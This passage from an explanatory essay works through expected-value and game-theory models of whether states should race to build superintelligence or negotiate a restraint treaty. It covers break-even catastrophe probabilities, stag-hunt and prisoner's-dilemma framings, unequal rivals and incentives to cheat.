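# How expected-value comparisons of an AI race and a restraint treaty depend on probability estimates

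## What is being compared, and how expected value compares it

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build AI that outperforms people at every mental task. Researchers use the term "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds humans at all of these tasks. Some people working on it fear that nobody will be able to control it, while others worry more about which government gets it first. One policy is to race, meaning that states or companies keep competing to build the most capable AI first. The alternative is negotiated restraint (a "treaty" for short), in which rivals agree to stop, cap or slow the development of the most advanced, or "frontier", systems.

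Analysts often compare an AI race with a restraint treaty by expected value. They list the possible outcomes of each policy, estimate each outcome's probability and value, multiply the two, and add up the products. The policy with the higher total ranks first. Most of the dispute is about the inputs, above all the probability of catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI.

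### Who argues what

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff have long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. In their view, even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, because governments already impose strict controls on risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry. This argument is about how much risk a society should tolerate. An expected-value comparison would also have to count the downsides of restraint, which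 Scher and colleagues concede are substantial: lost benefits from AI, the surrender of the American lead, secrets exposed to inspectors, losses for industry and some openings for authoritarian abuse.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces the opposing view, which favors racing, to four assumptions: (1) artificial general intelligence (AGI), which at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, is feasible soon; (2) whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world; (3) a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage; and (4) some rival is already racing or probably will. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has similarly argued that democracies must lead in AI and that, since they now have an advantage in computing power, their main task is to avoid squandering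 it.

Anthropic's chief executive nonetheless wants the whole field to go slower, so the camps partly overlap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating limits among companies in democracies, then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

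Not all critics of racing want a prohibition either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of the racing view but argue that racing is a bad bet even for the likely winner. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) have since restated the case for scholars of international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a country that races may be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of the AI.

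### Four options under two names

The debate over "race versus treaty" conflates four possibilities: racing, stopping alone, attempting a treaty, and having a treaty in force.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if its decisions about frontier AI aim mainly at getting to AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow those of its competitors.

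Stopping alone means halting while rivals remain free to continue. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would achieve much, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more hopeful estimate for slowing alone, a milder option. It puts China about six or seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not copy and learn from American ones. Slowing American laboratories would therefore also slow Chinese ones, and the United States could give up some speed and still keep its lead. The estimate covers restrictions and delays, so it does not show that a complete stop would be safe.

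An attempt to negotiate a treaty may fail, and the race would then continue, possibly with a smaller lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if it wants a mutual deal. Such an attempt has drawbacks and risks that a signed treaty does not.

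Once the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues was in force, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many), and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Members would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, since better algorithms let a small training run do what used to require a large one. The halt might last decades, with inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers checking compliance. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a violator's project.

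In late 2026 there was no such treaty, and it is debatable whether anyone was attempting one. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account had one line on the subject (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but it appeared in no written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay in Greek translation, notes that the heads of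 Anthropic and OpenAI have called for treaties on AI safety, but sees little hope for now of a binding one on the pace of development. In early December Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year (The Korea Times 2026, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*).

### Expected value in an orchard

A fruit grower can pick a crop today and sell it for $10,000. If the grower waits a week, the fruit will ripen and sell for $14,000, unless it hails, in which case the grower will salvage $2,000. Suppose the chance of hail is 20%. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × $14,000 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $11,600, which is more than the $10,000 from picking today.

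The break-even probability is the chance of hail at which the two options have equal expected value. Waiting is worth $14,000 if there is no chance of hail, and each percentage point of hail risk lowers that by $120, so it falls to $10,000, the value of the other option, when the chance of hail is one in three. A grower who cannot say whether the chance is 10% or 25% can still decide, because waiting has the higher expected value in both cases. A grower who can only say it is between 20% and 50% needs a better forecast. The break-even probability also depends on the stakes. If hail could kill the trees and leave the grower $60,000 out of pocket, it would drop from 33% to about 5%.

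Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs, one at a time or together, to see when the conclusion changes. If the chance of hail rises from 20% to 25%, waiting is still the better choice, worth $11,000. If the chance stays at 20% but the price of ripe fruit falls to $12,500, waiting is still better, worth $10,400. If both change, waiting is worth $9,875 and the grower should pick today, a reversal that testing each change separately would miss.

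### From a ranking to a scale

The orchard example has one decision-maker, but in an AI race both sides choose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because they think it is more dangerous than its proponents admit, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

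That is right, but barely. On the new numbers, racing still never does worse than holding back. Both score 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. The case against racing therefore has to rest on a claim outside the table, that a country's own choice affects what its rival does, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue at length.

They also ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously. An order is enough to find a dominant strategy, but calculating an expected value also requires a scale, because the order leaves open whether catastrophe is twice as bad as a rival's victory or a thousand times as bad. The scale's zero point can be chosen freely, since adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the highest expected value.

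Let mutual restraint be 0. Then W is the value of winning the race safely, L is the value of a rival winning safely, and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, so that catastrophe itself counts as −D. The letter q stands for the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. For a country with even odds of winning, racing has the expected value

(1 − q) × (W + L)/2 − q × D,

and the break-even catastrophe probability is the q at which this comes to 0.

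The zero is a baseline that stands for everything one expects from a world in which restraint holds, including the chance of building superintelligence safely later on. Someone who expects a halt to end in safe superintelligence should give W a modest value, since winning now would mostly bring the benefits forward, while someone who expects the halt to become permanent should give it a much larger one. L is negative if the winner would dominate everyone else, and could be positive if the benefits would spread.

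Much depends on which two options are compared. To illustrate with invented numbers, let W be 40, L −40, D 100 and q 10%, and assume q is the same whoever builds.

| Option | Assumption | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | Both sides comply | 0 |
| Racing | Even odds of winning | −10 |
| Attempting a treaty | 25% chance of success; after a failure the race resumes with a 40% chance of winning | −12.9 |
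| Stopping alone | The rival certainly builds | −46 |

A treaty in force beats racing. Racing narrowly beats attempting a treaty and easily beats stopping alone. An advocate of restraint who has the top row in mind and an advocate of racing who has the bottom row in mind could accept every figure and both claim that the figures support them. The result for the attempt is also sensitive to the assumption that failed talks reduce the lead. If they did not, the attempt's value would be −7.5 and it would beat racing.

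### The inputs

Comparing a race with a treaty requires a probability of catastrophe for each option, so using a single q for all of them is a simplification. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster, arguing that the odds depend on how people build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think haste raises those odds. A treaty would not reduce them to zero. Scher and colleagues accept that theirs could fail if some countries stay outside it or if member states run secret projects. The choice depends on how much the treaty lowers the probability of catastrophe, and a survey figure such as 10% does not measure that.

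A comparison also needs the odds of winning. Rendall and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees an American victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone has to win, since a rival state could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Poor odds of winning make W less likely. If a lead doesn't bring dominance, W is smaller and a rival's lead is less threatening.

The rival's behaviour is harder to treat as a fixed probability because it responds to one's own. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race, made on the assumption that China is racing, could lead China to start. Beliefs about the rival can also be too vague to test. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would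 have to be before it could safely slow down, and getting no clear answer from anyone.

A treaty must be both signed and kept to produce lasting restraint, so the probability of lasting restraint is the chance of signature multiplied by the chance that a signed treaty lasts. If those chances are 40% and 50%, the probability is 20%.

Finally, the value of each outcome depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from national self-interest, so a safe American victory is worth W to the United States and L to China. Someone who counts everybody's welfare equally would use one set of values for both countries. The value D and the probability q must also refer to the same event. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, which includes many disasters short of extinction. Multiplying the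 probability of any such catastrophe by the loss from extinction would overstate the danger of racing.

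## How likely catastrophe must be before restraint pays

A common argument for racing is that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither should stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted in August 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, argues that they are in one only if catastrophe is unlikely enough, and calculates how unlikely. A little algebra on the same payoffs gives two more break-even points. One is for whether a shared pause is better than a shared race, and the other is for how much one side must trust the other to pause before it should pause too.

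### Two players and four outcomes

Two rivals each choose once whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds and keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the other gets L. If it loses control, both lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

The model uses the same q regardless of who builds and how many are building, which favors racing if haste makes catastrophe more likely. The post also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, because it can defeat later ones or prevent them from existing. Whether catastrophe happens therefore depends on whether the winner's system is safe, however careful or careless the loser was. Finally, the post sets L at −W, so the loser loses exactly as much as the winner gains. Other models relax some of these assumptions. For instance, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert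 and colleagues, 2026) allows for a gap in capability between the rivals.

The last two columns here assume that W is 1, L is −1 and D is 9.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected value | If q = 5% | If q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Pause | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Build | Build | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pause | Build | (1 − q)L − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

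When q is 5%, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whether its rival pauses (0.50 against 0) or builds (−0.45 against −1.40), but when both build, both end up worse off than if both had paused.

When q is 20%, building is still better if the rival builds, but it is now worse if the rival pauses (−1.00 versus 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Both sides pausing and both sides building are equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, apply the same parable to the United States and China. In their version, the reward for cooperating is mostly avoiding dangerous misunderstandings and gaining from commerce, so their argument does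 not depend on an estimate of q.

### When breaking a pause stops paying

Suppose the rival is certain to pause. Building then brings W with probability 1 − q and costs D with probability q, so it is a bad bet if qD is greater than (1 − q)W, which is to say if

q > W/(W + D).

The break-even probability of catastrophe is 50% if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. At the break-even probability, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

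The formula includes neither L nor the odds of winning a contested race, because there is no contest when the rival pauses. As the post points out, fear of losing can therefore never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The usual argument for racing, that losing would be terrible, has no bearing on whether to break a pause that the other side is certain to keep.

Grace (2022) had already found the same switch in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She gave each player ten units of wealth, charged one unit for building, and let a lone builder take everything the other had. She then added a 50% chance that building by either or both players would destroy everything. Building alone is then worth −1, building together −6, and holding back while the other builds −10, so each player should do whatever the other does. Because W and D both equal 10, a q of 50% would be exactly the break-even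 probability if building were free. The one-unit charge makes holding back the better choice when the other player also holds back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reach a similar result using a model in which neither country can pause. One of two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If either hurries, both suffer an extra loss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and hurrying alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%. Hurrying alone then gains a country 16, before subtracting the shared loss. If that loss is 10, each country hurries whatever the other does. If it is 20, neither wants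 to be the only one hurrying, though each would still hurry if the other did. This change in incentives therefore applies to agreements to slow down as well as agreements to stop.

The prisoner's dilemma is still a popular starting point. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, begins with one and finds that the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that using such an argument against a moratorium assumes that the harm from losing control of superintelligence would be smaller than the expected benefit of supremacy. A similar assumption may hold for a missile, which mainly hurts the enemy, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much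 as anyone else.

### When a shared race beats a shared pause

A pause can be worth having even if both sides would be tempted to break it. For each side, a mutual race is better than a mutual pause only if

(1 − q)(W + L)/2 > qD.

If L is −W, the left side is zero, because each competitor is as likely to gain W as to lose it. Only the risk of catastrophe then affects the expected value of racing, so any q above zero makes a mutual race worse than a mutual pause.

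This result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner gains only what the loser loses. A commenter on the post objected that a rival who won would probably not destroy the losing side, and might well share many of its values. Suppose W is 1, L is only −0.5 and D is 9. Winning and losing then average 0.25, and both sides do better in a mutual race if q is below about 2.7%. The post's author agreed that this can happen, and noted that the break-even probability for breaking a pause stays at 10%.

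In a Deadlock game, both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such a game in each round of its race. Two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, while two who both develop safely get 1 each. Over a whole race, the unsafe pair would get 68 each and the safe pair 59 each, but unsafe players also run a growing risk of losing their whole payoff. Once that risk exceeds about 13%, the unsafe pair does worse, so the race as a whole is a dilemma even though each round is a Deadlock.

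What a treaty must do depends on q. With W at 1, L at −0.5 and D at 9, there is nothing to negotiate if q is below 2.7%, since both sides would reject even a perfectly enforced pause with no drawbacks of its own. Between 2.7% and 10%, both would gain from a treaty, but each would gain even more by breaking it alone, so the treaty would need penalties or some other way to remove the advantage of cheating. Above 10%, a country that is sure of the other's compliance has no reason to cheat. According to the post, such a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, and the hard part is verification and assurance.

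### How much trust a pause requires

Neither country can be sure the other will comply, so pausing is risky even when q is above the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the rival also pauses, and again let L be −W.

If the AI turns out to be safe, building improves a country's position by W whatever the rival does. Against a rival that pauses, the country gets W instead of 0. Against a rival that builds, it gets an even chance of W or −W, which is worth 0, instead of a certain −W. Allowing for the chance that the AI is not safe, the advantage of building is (1 − q)W. Its disadvantage is the added risk of catastrophe, which costs qD, but only if the rival pauses. If the rival builds, the danger is there anyway. Pausing is therefore the better bet only if pqD is greater than (1 − q)W, or

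p > (1 − q)W/(qD).

Suppose D is nine times W. If q is 10%, pausing makes sense only if the rival is certain to pause too. The required chance of the rival pausing falls to 63% at a q of 15%, 44% at 20% and 26% at 30%. A pause requires less trust as catastrophe becomes more likely, but it still requires a good deal over this range.

Someone can therefore believe that a treaty would be better for everyone and still rationally race. For example, suppose an official puts D at nine times W, q at 15%, and the chance that the rival will pause at 50%. With W set at 1, a mutual pause is worth 0 and a mutual race −1.35, so the official should favor a treaty that both sides would keep. Without one, pausing is worth −1.10 and building −0.93, so the official should build. If the rival's officials think the same way, both countries build and each gets −1.35. If the official instead put the chance that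 the rival will pause at 70%, with everything else unchanged, pausing would be the better choice.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which a country would race even if it cared only about survival. In the example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it builds to reduce its chance of the worst outcome from 20% to 10%.

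Katzke and Futerman are nonetheless optimistic. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and argue that because a race is so much worse than mutual restraint, a country needs only modest confidence in its rival, and verification can be far from perfect. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and leaves the other side with 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. But these payoffs are for a very dangerous race. If mutual restraint is set to 0 and the other payoffs are shifted to match, the LessWrong model gives the same values when D is nine times W and q is 50%, or when D is 81 times W and q is 10%. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller will need a higher chance than 11% that the rival will hold back.

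How bad it would be to lose the race matters here, although it made no difference when the rival was certain to pause. With q at 20% and D at nine times W, if losing is as bad as winning is good, the rival must be more than 44% likely to pause for pausing to have the higher expected value. If losing is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 67%.

At the other extreme, where the rival is certain to build, D drops out of the comparison because the country faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it builds or not. In the table above, with q at 20%, building against a rival that builds is worth −1.80 and pausing is worth −2.60. Doubling D to 18 changes these to −3.60 and −4.40, so building is still better by 0.80. Tan (2025) gets the same cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which uses a more elaborate model of when to deploy an AI. He describes a "suicide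 region" in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as catastrophe gets worse.

This appears to contradict the RAND result that a large enough shared loss makes restraint stable. Tan reconciles the two by pointing out that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race has started, while in his own model the race is under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. In the LessWrong model, this is a difference in p. A warning that catastrophe would be even worse than people thought might restrain a government that thinks its rival is undecided, but not one that is sure its rival will go ahead.

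Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so the fact that companies and governments are mostly racing does not show which game they are in. They may also have misjudged their own interests, which makes their behavior poor evidence that racing is worthwhile. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that are each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

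More complex models also tend to have a range in which either racing or restraint is possible. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), mutual racing remains an equilibrium even though a pause benefits both countries. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a model of competing firms in which low trust always leads to disaster, while at intermediate levels of trust the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two profit-seeking firms always race if the hazard is low, may race or hold back if it is intermediate, and do not race forever if it is high. The LessWrong model does not produce the last result, since a country that pauses alone there does nothing to reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a leader that stops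 makes both firms safer, at least until the other catches up.

### "Well north of 50%"

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is not a model for an AI treaty. Countries can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and they don't fire because the other side would fire back. Ash said that on the safety advocates' own view, building superintelligence is the same act as firing it. If one side secretly builds it and manages to align it, the side that kept its word has lost and cannot retaliate. He concluded that the deterrence argument fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

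*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that building superintelligence is more like firing a nuclear weapon than making one. Making nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gains by arming whatever its enemy does. Firing them is a stag hunt as long as both sides can retaliate, since nobody wants to fire first at an enemy that is holding back, but a country under attack may prefer to fire to weaken the next blow. The post then uses the break-even formula to answer Ash that 50% is the right figure only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. It treats a ratio of nine to one as conservative, because catastrophe means losing the whole future and probably extinction, and 99 to one as plausible. An agreement would then be game-theoretically feasible at a q of 10% or 1%, respectively.

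These figures assume that the rival is certain to pause, but in Ash's example of a secret project, the rival does not. Rearranging the condition for trust shows that, for a given p, pausing is the better bet when q is above W/(W + pD). Doubt about the rival has the same effect as a smaller D.

| | Rival certain to pause | 50% chance that it pauses | 10% chance that it pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = W | 50% | 67% | 91% |
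| D = 9W | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| D = 99W | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Someone who accepts the ratio of nine to one but gives the rival only a 10% chance of keeping its word should pause only if q is above 53%, which is close to Ash's figure. The post shows that he was wrong to think a treaty requires such a high q in general, but it does not show that a country that distrusts its rival should pause at 10%. At a ratio of 99 to one, even a very suspicious country should pause if q is above 9%, so Ash would have to dispute the ratio as well.

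Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because each side would have an incentive to break out and would fear that others will. A high enough q removes the incentive, but the fear remains, and a higher q only reduces the reassurance needed to overcome it.

The post then argues that the people in charge already take catastrophe seriously enough for a deal. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, Sam Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis has said that it is probably not negligible. How much these estimates favor a deal depends on the ratio of D to W. If a leader puts q at exactly 10% and D at nine times W, pausing breaks even only if the rival is certain to pause. If D is 99 times W, the same leader needs just a 9% chance that the rival will pause.

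### Bigger prizes and dangerous losers

A commenter on the post argued that the gain from winning might equal or exceed the loss from catastrophe. Catastrophe would kill everyone, but the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe to serve its own values. If W were three times D, breaking a pause would have the higher expected value at any q below 75%. The commenter doubted that real decision-makers reason on that scale, but suggested a more personal motive. A leader might see a quick victory as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that hardly anyone in government is thinking about life extension, although the heads of AI companies might be. The commenter expected officials to start thinking about it around the time they start taking extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

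However, if a pause would probably end in safe superintelligence, most of its value should be counted in the baseline rather than in W. How large W and D should be is partly an ethical question, and the model takes them as given.

The assumption that only the first system matters can also be challenged. Another commenter suggested a game in which everyone dies if either side builds, so neither side would ever want to build. The author replied that the model produces such a game only when q is 100%, but would produce it across a wide range of probabilities if a losing side's misaligned AI could also cause catastrophe.

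Now suppose that the loser's AI can also cause catastrophe. Let r be the probability that it does so if it is misaligned and the winner's AI is safe, and assume that the two systems fail independently. When its rival is building, a country still gains (1 − q)W by building too, but it also adds (1 − q)qr to the probability of catastrophe. If q is greater than W/(rD), the added danger outweighs the gain, and the country should pause even if it knows that its rival will build, so it does not need to trust the rival.

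With D at nine times W, and a losing system as deadly as a winning one, this happens at any q above 11%. The stag hunt, which covers every q from 10% up to certainty in the original model, shrinks to the range between 10% and 11%. If r is one half, the range extends to 22%, and if r is below one ninth, pausing against a rival that builds is never the better choice. The formula assumes that the two projects fail independently. If they use similar methods, they might well fail for the same reasons, and the second would then add less danger than the formula implies.

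## Cheating, detection and unequal rivals

In the LessWrong model, the rivals are equals who choose once and stick to their choices. In practice one side may be ahead, either may sign a treaty and secretly break it, and each can change course after seeing what the other does. Models that include these complications give different results on whether restraint can last, mostly because their assumptions differ about what a cheater could win and how soon its rival could respond.

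### When one side is ahead

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues model two states, one of which has a lead. Each state either races or pauses. The first to build superintelligence gets 1 if it is safe, and the other gets 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which ranges from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If the winner loses control, both states get −C, so C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused.

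Each state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap and on what the paper calls technological uncertainty. Luck matters more when uncertainty is higher. When uncertainty is low, having a small lead or choosing to race greatly improves a state's chance of winning. At the paper's low setting, a state that races against an equally capable state that pauses wins 82% of the time.

The model has four regions. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", they face a stag hunt. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause, and neither has to take the other's good faith for granted. If the winner takes all and uncertainty is low, the formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

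| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Trust problem | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 70% | below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | none | above 4.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | none | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

For equal rivals, a C of 1.6 makes catastrophe about four times as bad as winning is good, measured from mutual restraint, and a C of 8.9 makes it about 19 times as bad. The LessWrong post's nine-to-one ratio falls between these values, where the choice between racing and restraint depends on trust.

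Once the leader's chance of winning is above about 79%, the trust problem disappears, and a joint pause depends on whether the laggard fears catastrophe enough to accept second place. For example, a leader with a 90% chance would still have a 67% chance if it paused and the laggard raced, and its own system would then be safe, so it is willing to pause alone once C passes 1.0. The laggard has a 10% chance if both pause and can raise that to 33% by racing against a paused leader, so it keeps racing until C reaches 3.7.

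Roussel and colleagues associate Preemption with rivals who are neck and neck, but on their formulas the range of C in which both states must race is widest when the leader has a 79% chance of winning. That range extends up to 3.1, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals. At a C of 5, equal rivals may well race, but they could also both pause.

The boundaries fall if winning matters less or the outcome depends more on luck. For equal rivals, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the boundaries from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then raises the chance of winning by less.

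### A pause that can still win

In this model the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, even when both pause. Somebody always builds superintelligence, so "pausing" amounts to building it slowly and with perfect safety, which is very different from a treaty under which nobody builds it. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time.

Two of the four regions, Subversion and Safe Harmony, exist only because a paused state can beat a racing one in this model. If it never could, mutual racing would always be an equilibrium, as in the LessWrong model, though the Trust region would remain. The model therefore gives fairly good support to the claim that a moratorium can be in a state's interest if its rival also keeps to it, but much weaker support to the claim that self-interest could produce a moratorium without trust.

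The 15% estimate is also poorly supported. Roussel and colleagues justify it by citing median forecasts of human extinction of around 5% and a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They also cite an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They call 15% an evidence-based estimate but do not derive it from these figures. The share of researchers who give at least a 10% chance is not a probability of catastrophe, and a "bad" outcome need not involve losing control. The model also requires the difference in risk between racing and pausing, but these are estimates of overall risk.

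Changing the 15% risk moves the two boundaries in opposite directions, because the safety that a racing state gives up also determines how much speed it gains. For equal rivals, the boundaries are 2.9 and 5.2 if the risk is 5%, and 0.6 and 21 if it is 30%. A higher risk makes a pause easier to sustain between states that trust each other but harder to reach between states that don't, since a rival that gives up more safety is more likely to win. If the risk fell from 15% to 5% without changing the speed gain, both boundaries would rise, to 6.8 and 32.

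Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible, and point to open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people see losing control as increasingly bad. Most of this evidence shows that people are more worried, but not whether governments now regard catastrophe as worse relative to winning, which is what C measures.

### The odds a cheater needs

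A country can also sign a treaty and then break it in secret. Aarne and Petrie discuss AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The processor could prove what the chip has been doing or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they work out when a country would cheat on an agreement built around such chips.

Mutual compliance is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race safely is worth u. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Once one side discovers that the other has cheated, the treaty collapses and both race, and the first cheater wins with probability s. Cheating is then a bad bet if

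u(1 − q)s < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that u is at most 1.5 and q at least 10%. A cheater would then need at least a 74% chance of winning. They get the 10% by raising the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers, because that figure covers futures in which countries coordinate as well as those in which they race.

The cheater's break-even chance of winning is very sensitive to u:

| Value of winning (compliance = 1) | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 30% |
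|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | never pays | never pays |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 42% | 48% |

A figure below 50% means an equal rival would cheat even if the other side found out immediately. Aarne and Petrie think u could be from 2 to 10 for a state that values each extra bit of territory and resources as much as the last, and close to 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep what it has. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between the two, and nobody has measured it.

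The appendix also misstates the condition under which cheating is never worthwhile, whatever the cheater's chances. It gives q > 1/u, but setting s to 1 in the inequality gives q > 1 − 1/u. When u is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so the treaty is more stable than the appendix implies. It is less stable than implied when u is 3, because the threshold is then 67% rather than 33%. The corrected condition is the same as the W/(W + D) threshold for a rival that is certain to pause. The mistake does not affect the 74% figure, which comes directly from the inequality.

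Assigning zero to both defeat and catastrophe matters more. Relative to mutual restraint, this makes W 0.5, L −1 and D 1, so catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, and no worse than losing to the rival. If D were nine times W, a cheater facing a q of 10% would break even only if it were certain to win. Aarne and Petrie point out that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If that means losing is less bad than they assumed, cheating becomes more tempting. With L at −0.5 and everything else unchanged, a cheater needs only a 61% chance of winning.

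The same inequality applies to a country deciding whether to join. Aarne and Petrie say that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still sign. It would not sign under their main figures, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the treaty. It would sign if q were above 17%, or if concessions from its rival made the treaty worth more than 1.08 to it.

### How fast the other side can respond

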